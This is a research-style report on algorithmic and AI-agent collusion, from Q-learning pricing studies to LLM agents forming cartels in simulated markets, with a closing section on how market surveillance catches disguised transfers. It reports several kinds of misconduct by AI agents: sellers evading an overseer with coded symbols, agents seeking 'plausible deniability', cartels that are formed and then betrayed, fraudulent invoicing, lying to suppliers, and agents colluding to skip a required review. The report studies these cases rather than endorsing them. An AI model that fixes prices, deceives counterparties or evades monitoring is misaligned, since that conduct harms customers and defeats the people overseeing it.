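In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had Q-learning agents set prices for competing firms. The agents learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts, without exchanging any messages.

Tran and Yu (2026) reran the same game in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* Two firms each have costs of $1 a unit, and would charge $1.47 if they competed (the competitive price) or about $1.92 if they maximised their joint profit (the monopoly price). After 2.5 million rounds, the agents' prices had settled 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When the researchers forced one firm to undercut the other for a single round, its rival responded in the next round with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had undercut first lost money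 overall.

The agents also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, so they were reacting to any departure from the usual prices, not just to undercutting. This rule is cruder than one a human cartel would use, but it still makes undercutting unprofitable.

### A market where orders move the price

In a financial market, an agent often cannot see what its rivals are doing, only a price that everyone's orders have moved. Most of the trading experiments build on a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In it, informed traders learn what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and raises the price when that total is high, because informed traders may be doing the buying. An informed trader therefore pays a higher price the more it buys.

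With two informed traders, the price and each trader's profit are

*p* = *λ*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *u*)  and  (*v* − *p*)*x*ᵢ

where *v* is the asset's value and *p* its price, both measured from the usual level, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two traders' orders, *u* is the noise traders' total order, and *λ* is how far each unit ordered moves the price. A trader's intensity is its order per unit of *v*. If *v* and *u* have the same spread, competing traders each trade at an intensity of 0.71, and a cartel's members at 0.53.

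Suppose the value typically varies by $1 and the noise traders' total order by 1,000 shares. Both informed traders learn that the asset is worth $1 more than usual. On average, the results are:

| Behaviour | Shares each trader buys | Price rises by | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 707 | 67 cents | $236 |
| Both hold back | 530 | 50 cents | $265 |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 530 and 795 | 62.5 cents | $199 and $298 |

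Each trader earns 9/8 of the competitive profit when both hold back. A trader that cheats gains another $33 immediately. But if its partner then competed forever, cheating would not be worthwhile for a trader that values a dollar next period at more than 53 cents today.

Cheating is hard to detect because the cheat buys only 265 extra shares, while the noise traders' orders routinely vary by 1,000. A partner that retaliated whenever the price looked too high would mostly be reacting to random changes in the noise traders' orders.

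### Retaliation in quiet markets and bad learning in noisy ones

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders with two Q-learning agents. They added investors who buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, whatever the reason for the change. These investors might be pension funds hedging a risk or people trading on price charts. The agents remembered only the last round's price and value. The researchers ran 1,000 copies of each market until no agent had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

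With many of these unresponsive investors and little noise trading, the agents captured about 75% of the extra profit a cartel would make, which put their profits about 10% above the competitive level. They did this by reacting to prices. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively for one round, it gained, but in the next round both agents traded aggressively and lost. When the researchers removed the last price from the agents' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

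The agents could not tell cheating from random noise. When the researchers added an unexpected noise order equal to about 0.25% of an agent's usual order, it had no effect on average. Noise orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each set off a burst of aggressive trading. These bursts were about the same size and had largely faded two rounds later.

Dou and colleagues offer an explanation of how agents with no concept of punishment arrive at this behaviour. Aggressive trading earns more on average during the early random trials, so both agents adopt it. They then compete hard, which moves the price a lot and earns them little. After a small price move, an aggressive trade leads straight back to that unprofitable state, so the agents keep lowering their estimate of the trade's value. Eventually it drops below their estimate for a cautious trade, and both agents become cautious after small price moves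 but stay aggressive after large ones.

In markets with a lot of noise trading, the agents again earned more than competing traders would, but forcing one to cheat had no effect on the other. The high profits came from a flaw in how the agents learned. If an agent buys heavily just as the noise traders are also buying, it pays far too much, and its estimate of the value of heavy buying falls so low that it stops buying heavily. The estimate never recovers, because the agent updates estimates only for the actions it takes. A lucky result has no such lasting effect, because the agent repeats the action and the luck averages out. Heavy trades have the most variable results, so the agents tend to discard them. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the quiet market.

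When there were few unresponsive investors, the agents did not retaliate at any of the noise levels tested. Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders could not sustain collusion through prices in such a market. The market maker mainly tries to work out what the informed traders know. To keep any profit, the informed traders have to trade so cautiously that noise dominates the price, and they can learn little from it about whether anyone cheated.

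It is debatable whether the noisy case is collusion. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results. Agents collude if they earn more than they would by competing, even though each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. But the agents in the noisy case do not react to each other, so nothing enforces their restraint. Noise traders still lose money because the agents hold back, but the remedy is different because an agent that holds back through a learning error would earn more without it, which gives its owner a strong incentive to fix the error.

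Dou and colleagues doubt that owners would improve their algorithms, because if one firm did, its rivals would have to follow and all of them would earn lower profits. When the researchers let the agents choose their own learning rate, the agents settled on less accurate learning, although each could have gained by switching alone. But the agents also used Q-learning to make that choice. A firm's engineers can test an untried strategy on past data, and they are unlikely to rule it out because of one bad day.

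### Algorithms that plan

The agents described so far only react to past results. In a follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the same three economists gave Q-learning agents some ability to anticipate how a market would develop. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank, reports that the agents bought together when an asset's value rose, pushing the price above the new value. They then sold to investors who buy whatever has been going up, and the price came back down. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) calls the victims "positive-feedback investors".

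This would be more harmful than holding back, because it makes prices swing for no good reason. It also requires more coordination, since an agent that sells early can profit at the others' expense. Goldstein reports that something like the price-triggered retaliation in the quiet market keeps the agents cooperating, but that this alone doesn't sustain the scheme. Like the simpler agents, these agents exchanged no messages.

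### Cheating in a copy of the market

High profits alone cannot show whether agents are enforcing anything, so Tran and Yu test for enforcement directly. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories and all future random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to cheat for one round, then compare its rival's behaviour in the two versions. If both firms charge $1.81 and the cheater cuts its price to $1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge $1.63 in the copy and still $1.81 in the original.

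Even a firm that cares only about this round's profit would respond to a competitor's price cut, lowering its own price by roughly 40% as much in this game. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it exceeds that amount and cheating is unprofitable. As a check, they told some language models to punish cheating, and the test usually detected the punishment when the models could see their rival's orders. When the models could see only the total order flow, they kept punishing random noise and did not respond clearly to real cheating.

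The test found no retaliation between Q-learning agents in a basic Kyle market, even though the agents had closed 86% of the gap between competitive trading and a cartel's. An agent that cheated gained 23% of a round's competitive profit. Agents that ignored the future, and so could not have been deterred by retaliation, held back even more. Even a single agent with no rivals traded about a third less than it should have. The restraint vanished when the agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

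So far this supports Dou and colleagues, who also found a learning error and no retaliation in markets without many unresponsive investors. The disagreement is about the quiet market where Dou and colleagues did find retaliation. Tran and Yu repeated that experiment too, and the rival reacted in the expected direction in all five sets of runs, but the average reaction works out at less than 0.3% of a competitive order. Cheating was still profitable, though the gain was only about 1% of a round's competitive profit.

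The agents' settings may explain some of this. Agents in the original experiment gave each new result a weight of 1%, while Tran and Yu's standard agents use 15%, which makes them more prone to the learning error. Tran and Yu's agents also captured only 28% of a cartel's extra profit in the quiet market, compared with about 75% in the original, so they had less profit to protect. These results suggest that Q-learning agents can learn to retaliate through prices, but whether they retaliate strongly enough to deter cheating depends on details that no regulator could observe from outside.

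### Language models trained on a rival

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for profit. Most of these runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which can run on a laptop. They trained the model against one of three rivals, then paired it with a copy of itself. The results depended heavily on which rival it had trained against.

| Rival in training | Price when paired with a copy | Reaction to a 10% price cut | Does the cut pay? |
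|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | $1.50 | None | No, since the price is already close to competitive |
| One that copies the model's last price | $2.00 | None | Yes |
| One that often undercuts | $2.00 in most runs | Matches it in full | No in four of nine runs |

The model learned to keep prices high against the rival that copied its last price, because the rival matched any cut a round later, which hurt the model. That rival never undercut first, so the model didn't learn from it to punish undercutting. It learned to match price cuts from the rival that kept undercutting, because doing so won back customers at once. Two copies of this model then formed a working cartel, although nobody had trained them to do so.

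In one kind of pair, either firm could undercut the other without being punished. An investigator looking only at prices could not tell this kind from the other, because both charge twice their costs in nearly every round. Both also earn about one and a half times the competitive profit.

The cartel was fragile. The price of $2.00 is slightly above what a monopolist would charge, so cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other firm matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. Prices stayed high in seven of the nine runs. A 10% cut was unprofitable in four of those seven, though only barely in two. In the remaining two of the nine, the copies' prices collapsed, often to cost or below. With so few runs, the true share in which a 10% cut is unprofitable could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

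A price war would have earned the model more than matching, because it would have stopped the rival from undercutting for ten rounds. None of the models learned this without help. In each run, the model had about 40,000 chances to start a price war but started only 5 to 23, too few to learn that it worked. When the researchers replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained on the results, the model learned the strategy in all four runs. Simple Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

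This suggests that training can produce a cartel by accident, but only from behaviour the model already tends to try. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, were no more likely to start a price war. A much stronger model might think of starting one without having to discover it by chance.

### Language models that only follow a prompt

Most firms that use language models will describe the task in a prompt rather than train the models on a market. Tran and Yu tested thirteen models this way. They told the models to maximise total profit and did not mention collusion.

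In the trading market, none of the pairs punished cheating. Two of 140 tests showed a statistically significant reaction, and about three would be expected by chance. Some pairs still looked like cartels because they largely ignored the amount of noise trading. If noise trading quadruples, an informed trader should quadruple its orders, because the extra trading makes them easier to absorb. Two copies of Qwen3-8B raised theirs by only about 16%. By the usual measure, that pair looked highly competitive when noise trading was low and more restrained than a cartel when it was high. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded at the competitive level in both cases.

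In the pricing game, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a firm interested only in current profit would have matched about 37% of it. The researchers then restarted one of its high-price sessions with the same history and notes, but told it that only the current round counted. It then matched 40% of the cut, even though its notes still included the instruction to match cuts. The full response therefore depended on future rounds counting. But only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

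The models' written responses were a poor predictor of their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, while other models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs but did not retaliate. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send each other one message per round, about four in five messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and the traders still did not react to cheating. These models therefore lacked a reason to keep an agreement, and being able to send messages did not give them one.

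These tests did not cover other companies' leading models or agents with outside tools, so they are weak evidence about what the strongest agents would do.

### From simulations to real markets

Goldstein argues that simulations of AI agents are unusually good evidence about real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, but algorithms are unlikely to, "as they do not know the difference between the two". The same Q-learning program would indeed behave the same way in a real market that worked exactly like the simulated one, but real markets differ from the simulation in ways that affect what an agent learns.

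One difference is the amount of practice. The agents in the study by Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their strategies stabilized. Dou and colleagues suggest thinking of each round as trading in a derivative that is about to expire. Even if a hundred such contracts expired every trading day, 20 million rounds would take about 800 years. A firm would therefore have to train its agent in its own simulation, where the agent would learn to trade against whatever rivals the firm had included.

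Language models may not carry their behaviour even from one simulation to another. Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost by ten, which does not change the economics. Seven pairs of models had learned to match price cuts and kept prices high, but two of them no longer did so after the change. Models trained against copies of themselves still added about 50 cents to their costs, when competing firms would have added $4.73.

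The agents in the trading experiments also used the same algorithm with the same settings and received the same information, so an equal split suited both and neither had to pay the other. In the metal auction only one agent can win, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the two could agree on the winner without a payment or a promise.

Evidence from real trading could resolve some of these doubts, but Goldstein acknowledges that there are no data on which traders use which algorithms. The best-known field evidence comes from petrol retailing. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad et al., 2024) studied German filling stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Profit margins rose at stations that appeared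 to have adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

That pattern is what we would expect if the software weakened competition. If it had only helped each station understand its own customers, stations with no competitors should have gained too. But the researchers could not test for retaliation as Tran and Yu did, because they could not copy a town and force one station in the copy to cut its price.

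The finding is also weak evidence about financial trading. Filling stations post their prices publicly and face the same nearby rivals every day, and a new competitor would have to build a station. On an anonymous exchange, a trader sees a price that thousands of others have moved, and a new competitor needs only an account. German stations resemble Calvano and colleagues' pricing game, in which simulated agents do punish cheating. The closest financial counterpart is probably a market in which a few dealers quote prices under their own names, as on Nasdaq in the early 1990s.

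## What language-model agents would need, and what they have been seen to do

Most of the language models that Tran and Yu tested could not talk to each other, and few of them colluded. Models that can write to their rivals have often behaved worse, and in simulated markets they have proposed price floors, joined cartels and then cheated on them. None of these experiments has found AI agents paying each other through disguised trades or bets.

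For A's agent to buy off B's agent with cheap weather contracts, five things would have to be true:

- The agents are free to choose their own trades.
- They gain something by helping each other.
- Each can find a willing partner and recognise it.
- Each can rely on the other to return a favour.
- The trades look ordinary to anyone who checks them.

The scheme fails if any one of these five conditions is missing. The conditions are related, because two agents that deal with each other every day for years will find it easier to recognise each other, build up trust and spread a payment over many small trades. If each condition had an even chance of being true, all five would therefore hold together more often than the roughly 3% of the time expected if they were unrelated.

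### Freedom to trade

Some agents already handle real money with nobody watching each step. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, let three leading models start five businesses each. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and that no human could help. All 15 lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but made no sales. Another business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales but lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

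Agents with this much freedom sometimes act in ways nobody planned. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One model, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The testers cancelled the invoices at once.

Neither test was about trading, though, and a purchasing agent that can only submit bids cannot pay anyone. To sell 80,000 weather contracts, A's agent would need permission to trade on an exchange for event contracts and enough money to cover a loss of $48,000. Few firms seem to have given an agent both, since asset managers still rarely let AI trade on its own.

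In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to do much more business with each other, at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee. If that happens, more agents will be able to disguise payments as trades. For now, a firm can prevent its purchasing agent from doing this by not giving it a trading account.

### What a payment means to an agent

When firm A's agent deliberately loses $8,000 to firm B's agent, the money goes to firm B, so the payment can influence B's agent only if a richer firm B helps the agent achieve its goals.

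In the metal auction, both firms gain at the mine's expense. After the side payment, firm A makes $12,000 instead of $4,000, and firm B makes $8,000 instead of nothing. The agents need no aims of their own to do this, as long as each pursues its firm's profit and counts the money that arrives through the trading account. But if firm B judges its agent only on how much metal it buys and at what price, the agent will seem to have failed by staying out of the auction, despite the $8,000.

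Suppose instead that there is no auction and A's agent loses $8,000 to B's. Firm A is then in the position of the customer whom the broker Mark Miller robbed. B's agent sees a profit like any other, but a loyal agent of firm A has no reason to provide it. Two disloyal agents would also gain nothing by taking turns, because if one sends $8,000 in May and the other returns it in June, both firms have the money they started with, minus fees.

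A transfer that enriches firm B at firm A's expense therefore needs a further explanation. Someone may have taken control of A's agent, B's agent may have talked it into a bad trade, or A's agent may care about something other than A's money.

An agent might care about its score. Suppose firm A will replace its agent if the agent shows a loss for the quarter, while firm B's agent is comfortably ahead. B's agent loses $8,000 to A's agent in September and wins it back in October. Neither firm has gained anything, but A's agent has passed its review. If an agent has to pay for its own computing from what it earns, a payment could also keep it running.

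Agents have already helped each other do better at a task, though without payments. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on the public internet by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers to web-search tasks, many on a small German wiki, in a way their developers had not intended.

An agent might also have a larger aim that its firm does not share. Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, calls acquiring capital "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". Two copies of a model that shared such an aim might not mind which of them received the money, as long as the recipient could spend it. This is speculation, because none of the experiments described here shows agents moving money for that purpose. Collusion that makes money for both firms is a more immediate concern, since an ordinary instruction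 to maximise profit may be enough to prompt it.

### Sellers that can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave language models that instruction and a way to talk. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest offers, and each matched pair traded at the average of their two prices. The researchers treated $90, the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, as the competitive price.

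In some sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt did not suggest using these messages to collude. In one variation, a separate model read the messages for signs of collusion, and in another, a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission any seller that did not keep up its profit margins. The sellers in these sessions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

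| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and a threat from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and a threat | $96.16 | $450 |

When the sellers could talk, their written reasoning showed more signs of coordination, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and became more alike. But the average trade price was only $2.81 higher, and the margins of error for the two conditions overlap. The sellers also seem to have earned less. The averages imply that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots per session, compared with about 79 when they could not talk, because they held out for prices that buyers would not pay.

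When sellers could exchange messages, prices averaged more than $4 lower with an overseer than without one. The overseer had warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded, and if it found clear collusion, it limited all of them to five characters per message. Some sellers still tried to coordinate with single symbols such as "↓", which the researchers read as a suggestion to lower prices.

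The chief executive's threat cancelled that effect completely. It is less clear that the threat made the sellers collude. The sellers learned from it that management was tracking the average price of their trades, so each might have held out for a high price on its own, a possibility Agrawal and colleagues mention. Pressure can also push agents towards other misconduct. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated agents running small businesses. Financial losses changed which tools the agents chose, and the new choices were often harmful.

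Using $90 as the benchmark is also a problem because, with five buyers, five sellers and one lot each, every lot can sell at any price from $80 to $100, and a seller gains nothing by undercutting. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran into this problem when repeating the experiment with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna, in five sessions that included both the chat and the threat. All five sellers asked the same price every round, but only one session was trading above $92 after 20 rounds. When Cahyono wiped sellers' memories, those sellers read the public record of trades and matched the last price.

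*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that markets of language models reach the competitive price less reliably than markets of people. Collusion is only one possible reason, so a high price is weak evidence of collusion in these experiments. Better evidence comes from what the sellers write to each other and from how their behaviour changes when someone reads those messages.

An informal experiment posted online found many such messages. Models from several companies, told only to maximise profit, used an optional chat to agree on minimum prices and to take turns winning, much as human cartels do when they trade favours instead of paying each other. The games were small, with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds, and another language model judged which messages counted as collusion.

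### Cartels of vending machines

Newer models have competed in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by Andon Labs. Each model operates a vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as it can in one simulated year. The models can email each other, trade goods and send money, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises press reports.

Anthropic's Claude models have repeatedly formed price cartels on Vending-Bench. Futurism reported one by Opus 4.6, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined them, though less than earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 always declined.

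In 24 further business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but its emails were also more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8's to be about coordination.

Among the next models, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that those three models played four games in September 2026 without colluding. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

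These models had not become honest in general, as all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 understated each price it had paid by about a fifth when it told a new supplier what its previous distributor had charged.

A model's willingness to collude can evidently change completely from one version to the next, so results for one model are weak evidence about its successor. They may also be weak evidence about real markets, since Fable 5 sometimes justified its behaviour by noting that the customers were part of a simulation. Andon Labs' December test used newer models and real money, but the businesses sold unrelated things, such as funeral programmes and translations, so they had little opportunity to fix prices.

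### Finding a partner

The vending-machine agents used human pseudonyms. TechFeed reports that they knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models. Agents can therefore collude without recognising a copy of themselves, but they need a willing rival, and not all agents are good at finding one.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would choose to collude in two four-player games, a card game about bluffing and a game about harvesting apples. They offered one agent a secret advantage, either a private channel to a partner or private strategy hints for both of them, and told the agent that this was unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the alliance began only if the partner agreed.

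Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the offers to share hints. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer it received, but it sent 97% of its own to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused them all, so only 3% led to an alliance. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake, and 5% of its offers led to an alliance.

In these games, an agent faced no penalty if another agent refused its invitation. In a real market, the agent that refused could report the invitation to its principal or a regulator.

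Refusals also depended heavily on wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B turned down every offer that Zeng and Rudzicz described as unfair. When the offers were described neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time. Four more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutrally worded offers.

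This matters for disguised payments because nobody would label a cheap weather contract as unfair. An agent that refuses to fix prices might still pay 40 cents for contracts worth 50. But if B's agent sees only a bargain, it will take the $8,000 and bid as usual in the next auction. The payment can affect its bidding only if B's agent understands what the money is for, and the more plainly A's agent explains that, the more likely a scrupulous agent is to refuse.

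On an anonymous exchange, even a willing partner would be hard to recognise unless the agents had some other way to contact each other.

### Returning the favour

Many of the cartels in these simulations did not last. Reece (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch report, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64 and made it the cheapest seller.

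*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 one. Sol still finished slightly ahead of Opus 5, with about $7,400 to its $7,000. These agents seem able to make bargains and to see that they can profit by breaking them, which makes agreements to pay each other unreliable.

The metal auction has the same difficulty. A's agent could win and never pay B's agent, or B's agent could take payment in advance and bid anyway. Suppose the same auction takes place every month, A's agent is supposed to pay after each one, and B's agent will never stay out again if A's agent fails to pay. By not paying, A's agent gains $8,000 once and loses $8,000 in each later month, so paying is worthwhile as long as it values a dollar next month at 50 cents or more today. Event contracts that reward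 B's agent for staying out could replace some of the trust this arrangement requires.

Language models can follow this logic when a prompt states it explicitly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gave bidders the whole strategy in their prompt, which was to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a rival that did the same, and punish one that took advantage. Within ten rounds the bidders settled close to the best joint outcome, and one explicitly worked out that continuing to cooperate was better than retaliating over a slightly higher bid. Tran and Yu's traders, which had no such instructions, proposed acting together but never threatened to punish cheating.

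Cahyono's main experiment, in which pairs of agents checked each other's work on computer code, seems to show more loyalty. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the log was always too long for the messages they could send. Each agent earned 10 points for a correct verdict on its partner's work and another 10 when its partner's verdict on its own work was correct, so accepting good work without the log earned both agents points. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both accept, which is a loose use of the word because the pair breaks a rule but takes nothing from a competitor or customer.

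Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history, changed one thing and let the pair continue. In the main runs, 15 pairs of each model behaved as follows:

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both still accept after hearing that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Remaining agent still accepts after its partner is replaced and rewards stop | 73% | 99% | 56% |
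| Newcomer accepts in that case | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both accept after losing their memory when rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the rewards continued, collusion usually returned after one colluder was replaced, even when the newcomer was a different model. It re-formed within five rounds in 69 of 90 such runs.

But these results are not good evidence that agents return favours. After the rewards stopped, the remaining agent kept accepting the newcomer's work, even though the newcomer never accepted its work in return. An agent that was trading favours would have stopped accepting it. The agents seem instead to have learned that a summary was good enough and kept acting on that whoever their partner was.

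A smaller test with ten GPT-6-Luna histories supports this reading, since the collusion hardly spread beyond the one rule each pair was used to breaking. One agent admitted that its work might be wrong, reminded its partner that it had accepted the partner's last answer, and asked for the same in return. The partners, which had been colluding until then, accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. When an auditor asked whether they had received the complete log, they also gave no false answers in 60 replies, although telling the truth lost their partner points.

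An agent that is willing to return a favour must also remember it. After the rewards stopped, Cahyono limited the memory of five GPT-6-Luna pairs to their last two rounds, and their collusion ended immediately. A purchasing agent that starts each auction with an empty memory would know that it owed B's agent a favour only if it found a record of it in its firm's files.

### Looking ordinary

Some models pay attention to how their collusion will look. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, a seller that had been warned an overseer was watching planned a message to test the other sellers' mood "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing the practice to a rival as "market stabilization" that would offer "plausible deniability".

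Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits may depend more on how easily others could detect an act than on how much harm it does. If so, the model might be more willing to make disguised payments, which are harder to spot than fraud. Andon Labs acknowledges that one test is weak evidence for its explanation. The model may instead have learned firmer rules about fraud than about prices.

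Hiding a payment also takes much more than wanting to look innocent. A's agent would have to find a bet with no clear market price, make sure B's agent took the other side, and have a believable reason for losing. None of these experiments tested whether a language model can do all three.

The closest example of a payment through an ordinary trade comes from the vending machines. According to a second-hand report in TechFeed, Opus 5 offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. If it sold a rival 200 drinks at 20 cents below the going rate (invented figures), it would be paying the rival $40 not to undercut it. Members of the vitamins cartel compensated each other in much the same way, with cheap supplies. But Opus 5 did not disguise the payment, because the offer itself made the discount depend on the rival's prices.

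In a related plan, Fable 5 meant to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This dependence would have worked as a threat, so Fable 5 would not have needed to pay the competitor.

Research on colluding language models appears to contain no experiment or incident in which AI agents paid each other through disguised trades or bets. This absence is weak evidence about whether they could. Agents in the vending simulation had no need for disguise because they could email each other and send money openly, and the metal sellers could trade only metal. Researchers could also have missed a real case on a crypto exchange or a prediction market. In the simulations, they found the collusion largely by reading the agents' messages and reasoning, which an exchange looking only at trades would not see.

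## How market surveillance looks for disguised transfers

Exchanges and regulators rarely see what trading agents write to each other, but they can see much of what the agents trade. Market surveillance, which searches trading records for forbidden conduct, can catch crude money passes but is much weaker against small payments spread over thousands of ordinary trades. The best measurements of how well it works come from studies of fake trading volume on crypto exchanges and prediction markets, and none of these studies concerns payments between AI agents.

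### What the records contain

The largest of these records is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a US database of orders for stocks and stock options. It records when a customer places each order, where brokers send it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or fills it. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the database took in 154 trillion such events in 2024, about ten times the yearly number in its 2016 plan. One of its forerunners was an audit trail that the SEC made Nasdaq's dealer association build in 1996, after the inquiry into the missing odd eighths.

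Regulators can use a customer number in the Consolidated Audit Trail database to follow one customer's trading across brokers and accounts. Since January 2026 the database no longer has to hold names, because of worries about privacy and hacking, so a regulator who finds a suspicious pattern must ask the brokers who the customers are. On 20 November the SEC proposed to take over the database from the exchanges and brokers' regulator that run it, while collecting substantially the same data (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

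The audit trail does not cover futures, swaps or event contracts. Futures exchanges keep their own order records. Since the financial reforms of 2010, US firms have had to report their swaps to databases called swap data repositories, which the CFTC can search for the parties, price and size of each contract. None of these records includes the auction where A's and B's agents bid for metal.

Polymarket, a large prediction market, settles its trades on a blockchain, a database that anyone can read. The blockchain lists each completed trade and the two wallets involved. A wallet is an account identified by a string of characters instead of a name, so researchers can see which wallets traded with each other but usually not who owns them.

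### The standard alerts

Surveillance software searches these records for patterns that disguised transfers tend to leave. Each pattern can also have an innocent cause.

| Pattern | Honest trading that also produces it |
|---|---|
| Two accounts send opposite orders of the same size within seconds | Two programs react to the same news |
| The same two accounts keep trading with each other | One dealer handles most of the trade in an unpopular contract |
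| A trade happens well away from the market price | A fund has to sell in a hurry |
| An account buys and soon sells the same amount | A market maker does its normal business |
| One account steadily loses to another | One trader has worse forecasts |

The OneChicago money passes showed nearly all of these patterns at once, and the exchange acted within ten days of the first trade. One pattern alone is weak evidence. For example, on a prediction market for the 2012 US presidential election, two of the largest traders closed more than half of their positions within the same second, but they were profiting from price differences, not passing money.

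*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) removes suspected wash trades from Polymarket data by measuring how concentrated each buyer's trading is among counterparties. It squares the share of the buyer's trading done with each counterparty and adds up the squares. A buyer who trades equally with two others scores 0.5, and one who trades equally with a hundred scores 0.01. The study drops purchases by buyers who score 0.5 or more. But a newcomer who has made a single trade scores 1, so the measure means little until an account has traded many times. It is also more informative on an anonymous exchange than in private dealing, where an honest firm may prefer to trade with one dealer.

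### Strangers in the order book

An open order book makes a payment harder to deliver, because a stranger may take the order. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two Polymarket wallets, MAY175 and MAY176, that passed the same 7,291 contracts back and forth about 90 times in half an hour. A stranger then seems to have filled one of the orders. Both wallets were left holding 7,291 contracts, and one of them later had to sell to the market. The stranger traded at roughly the market price, but if the order had been priced away from the market to disguise a gift, the stranger would have collected the difference.

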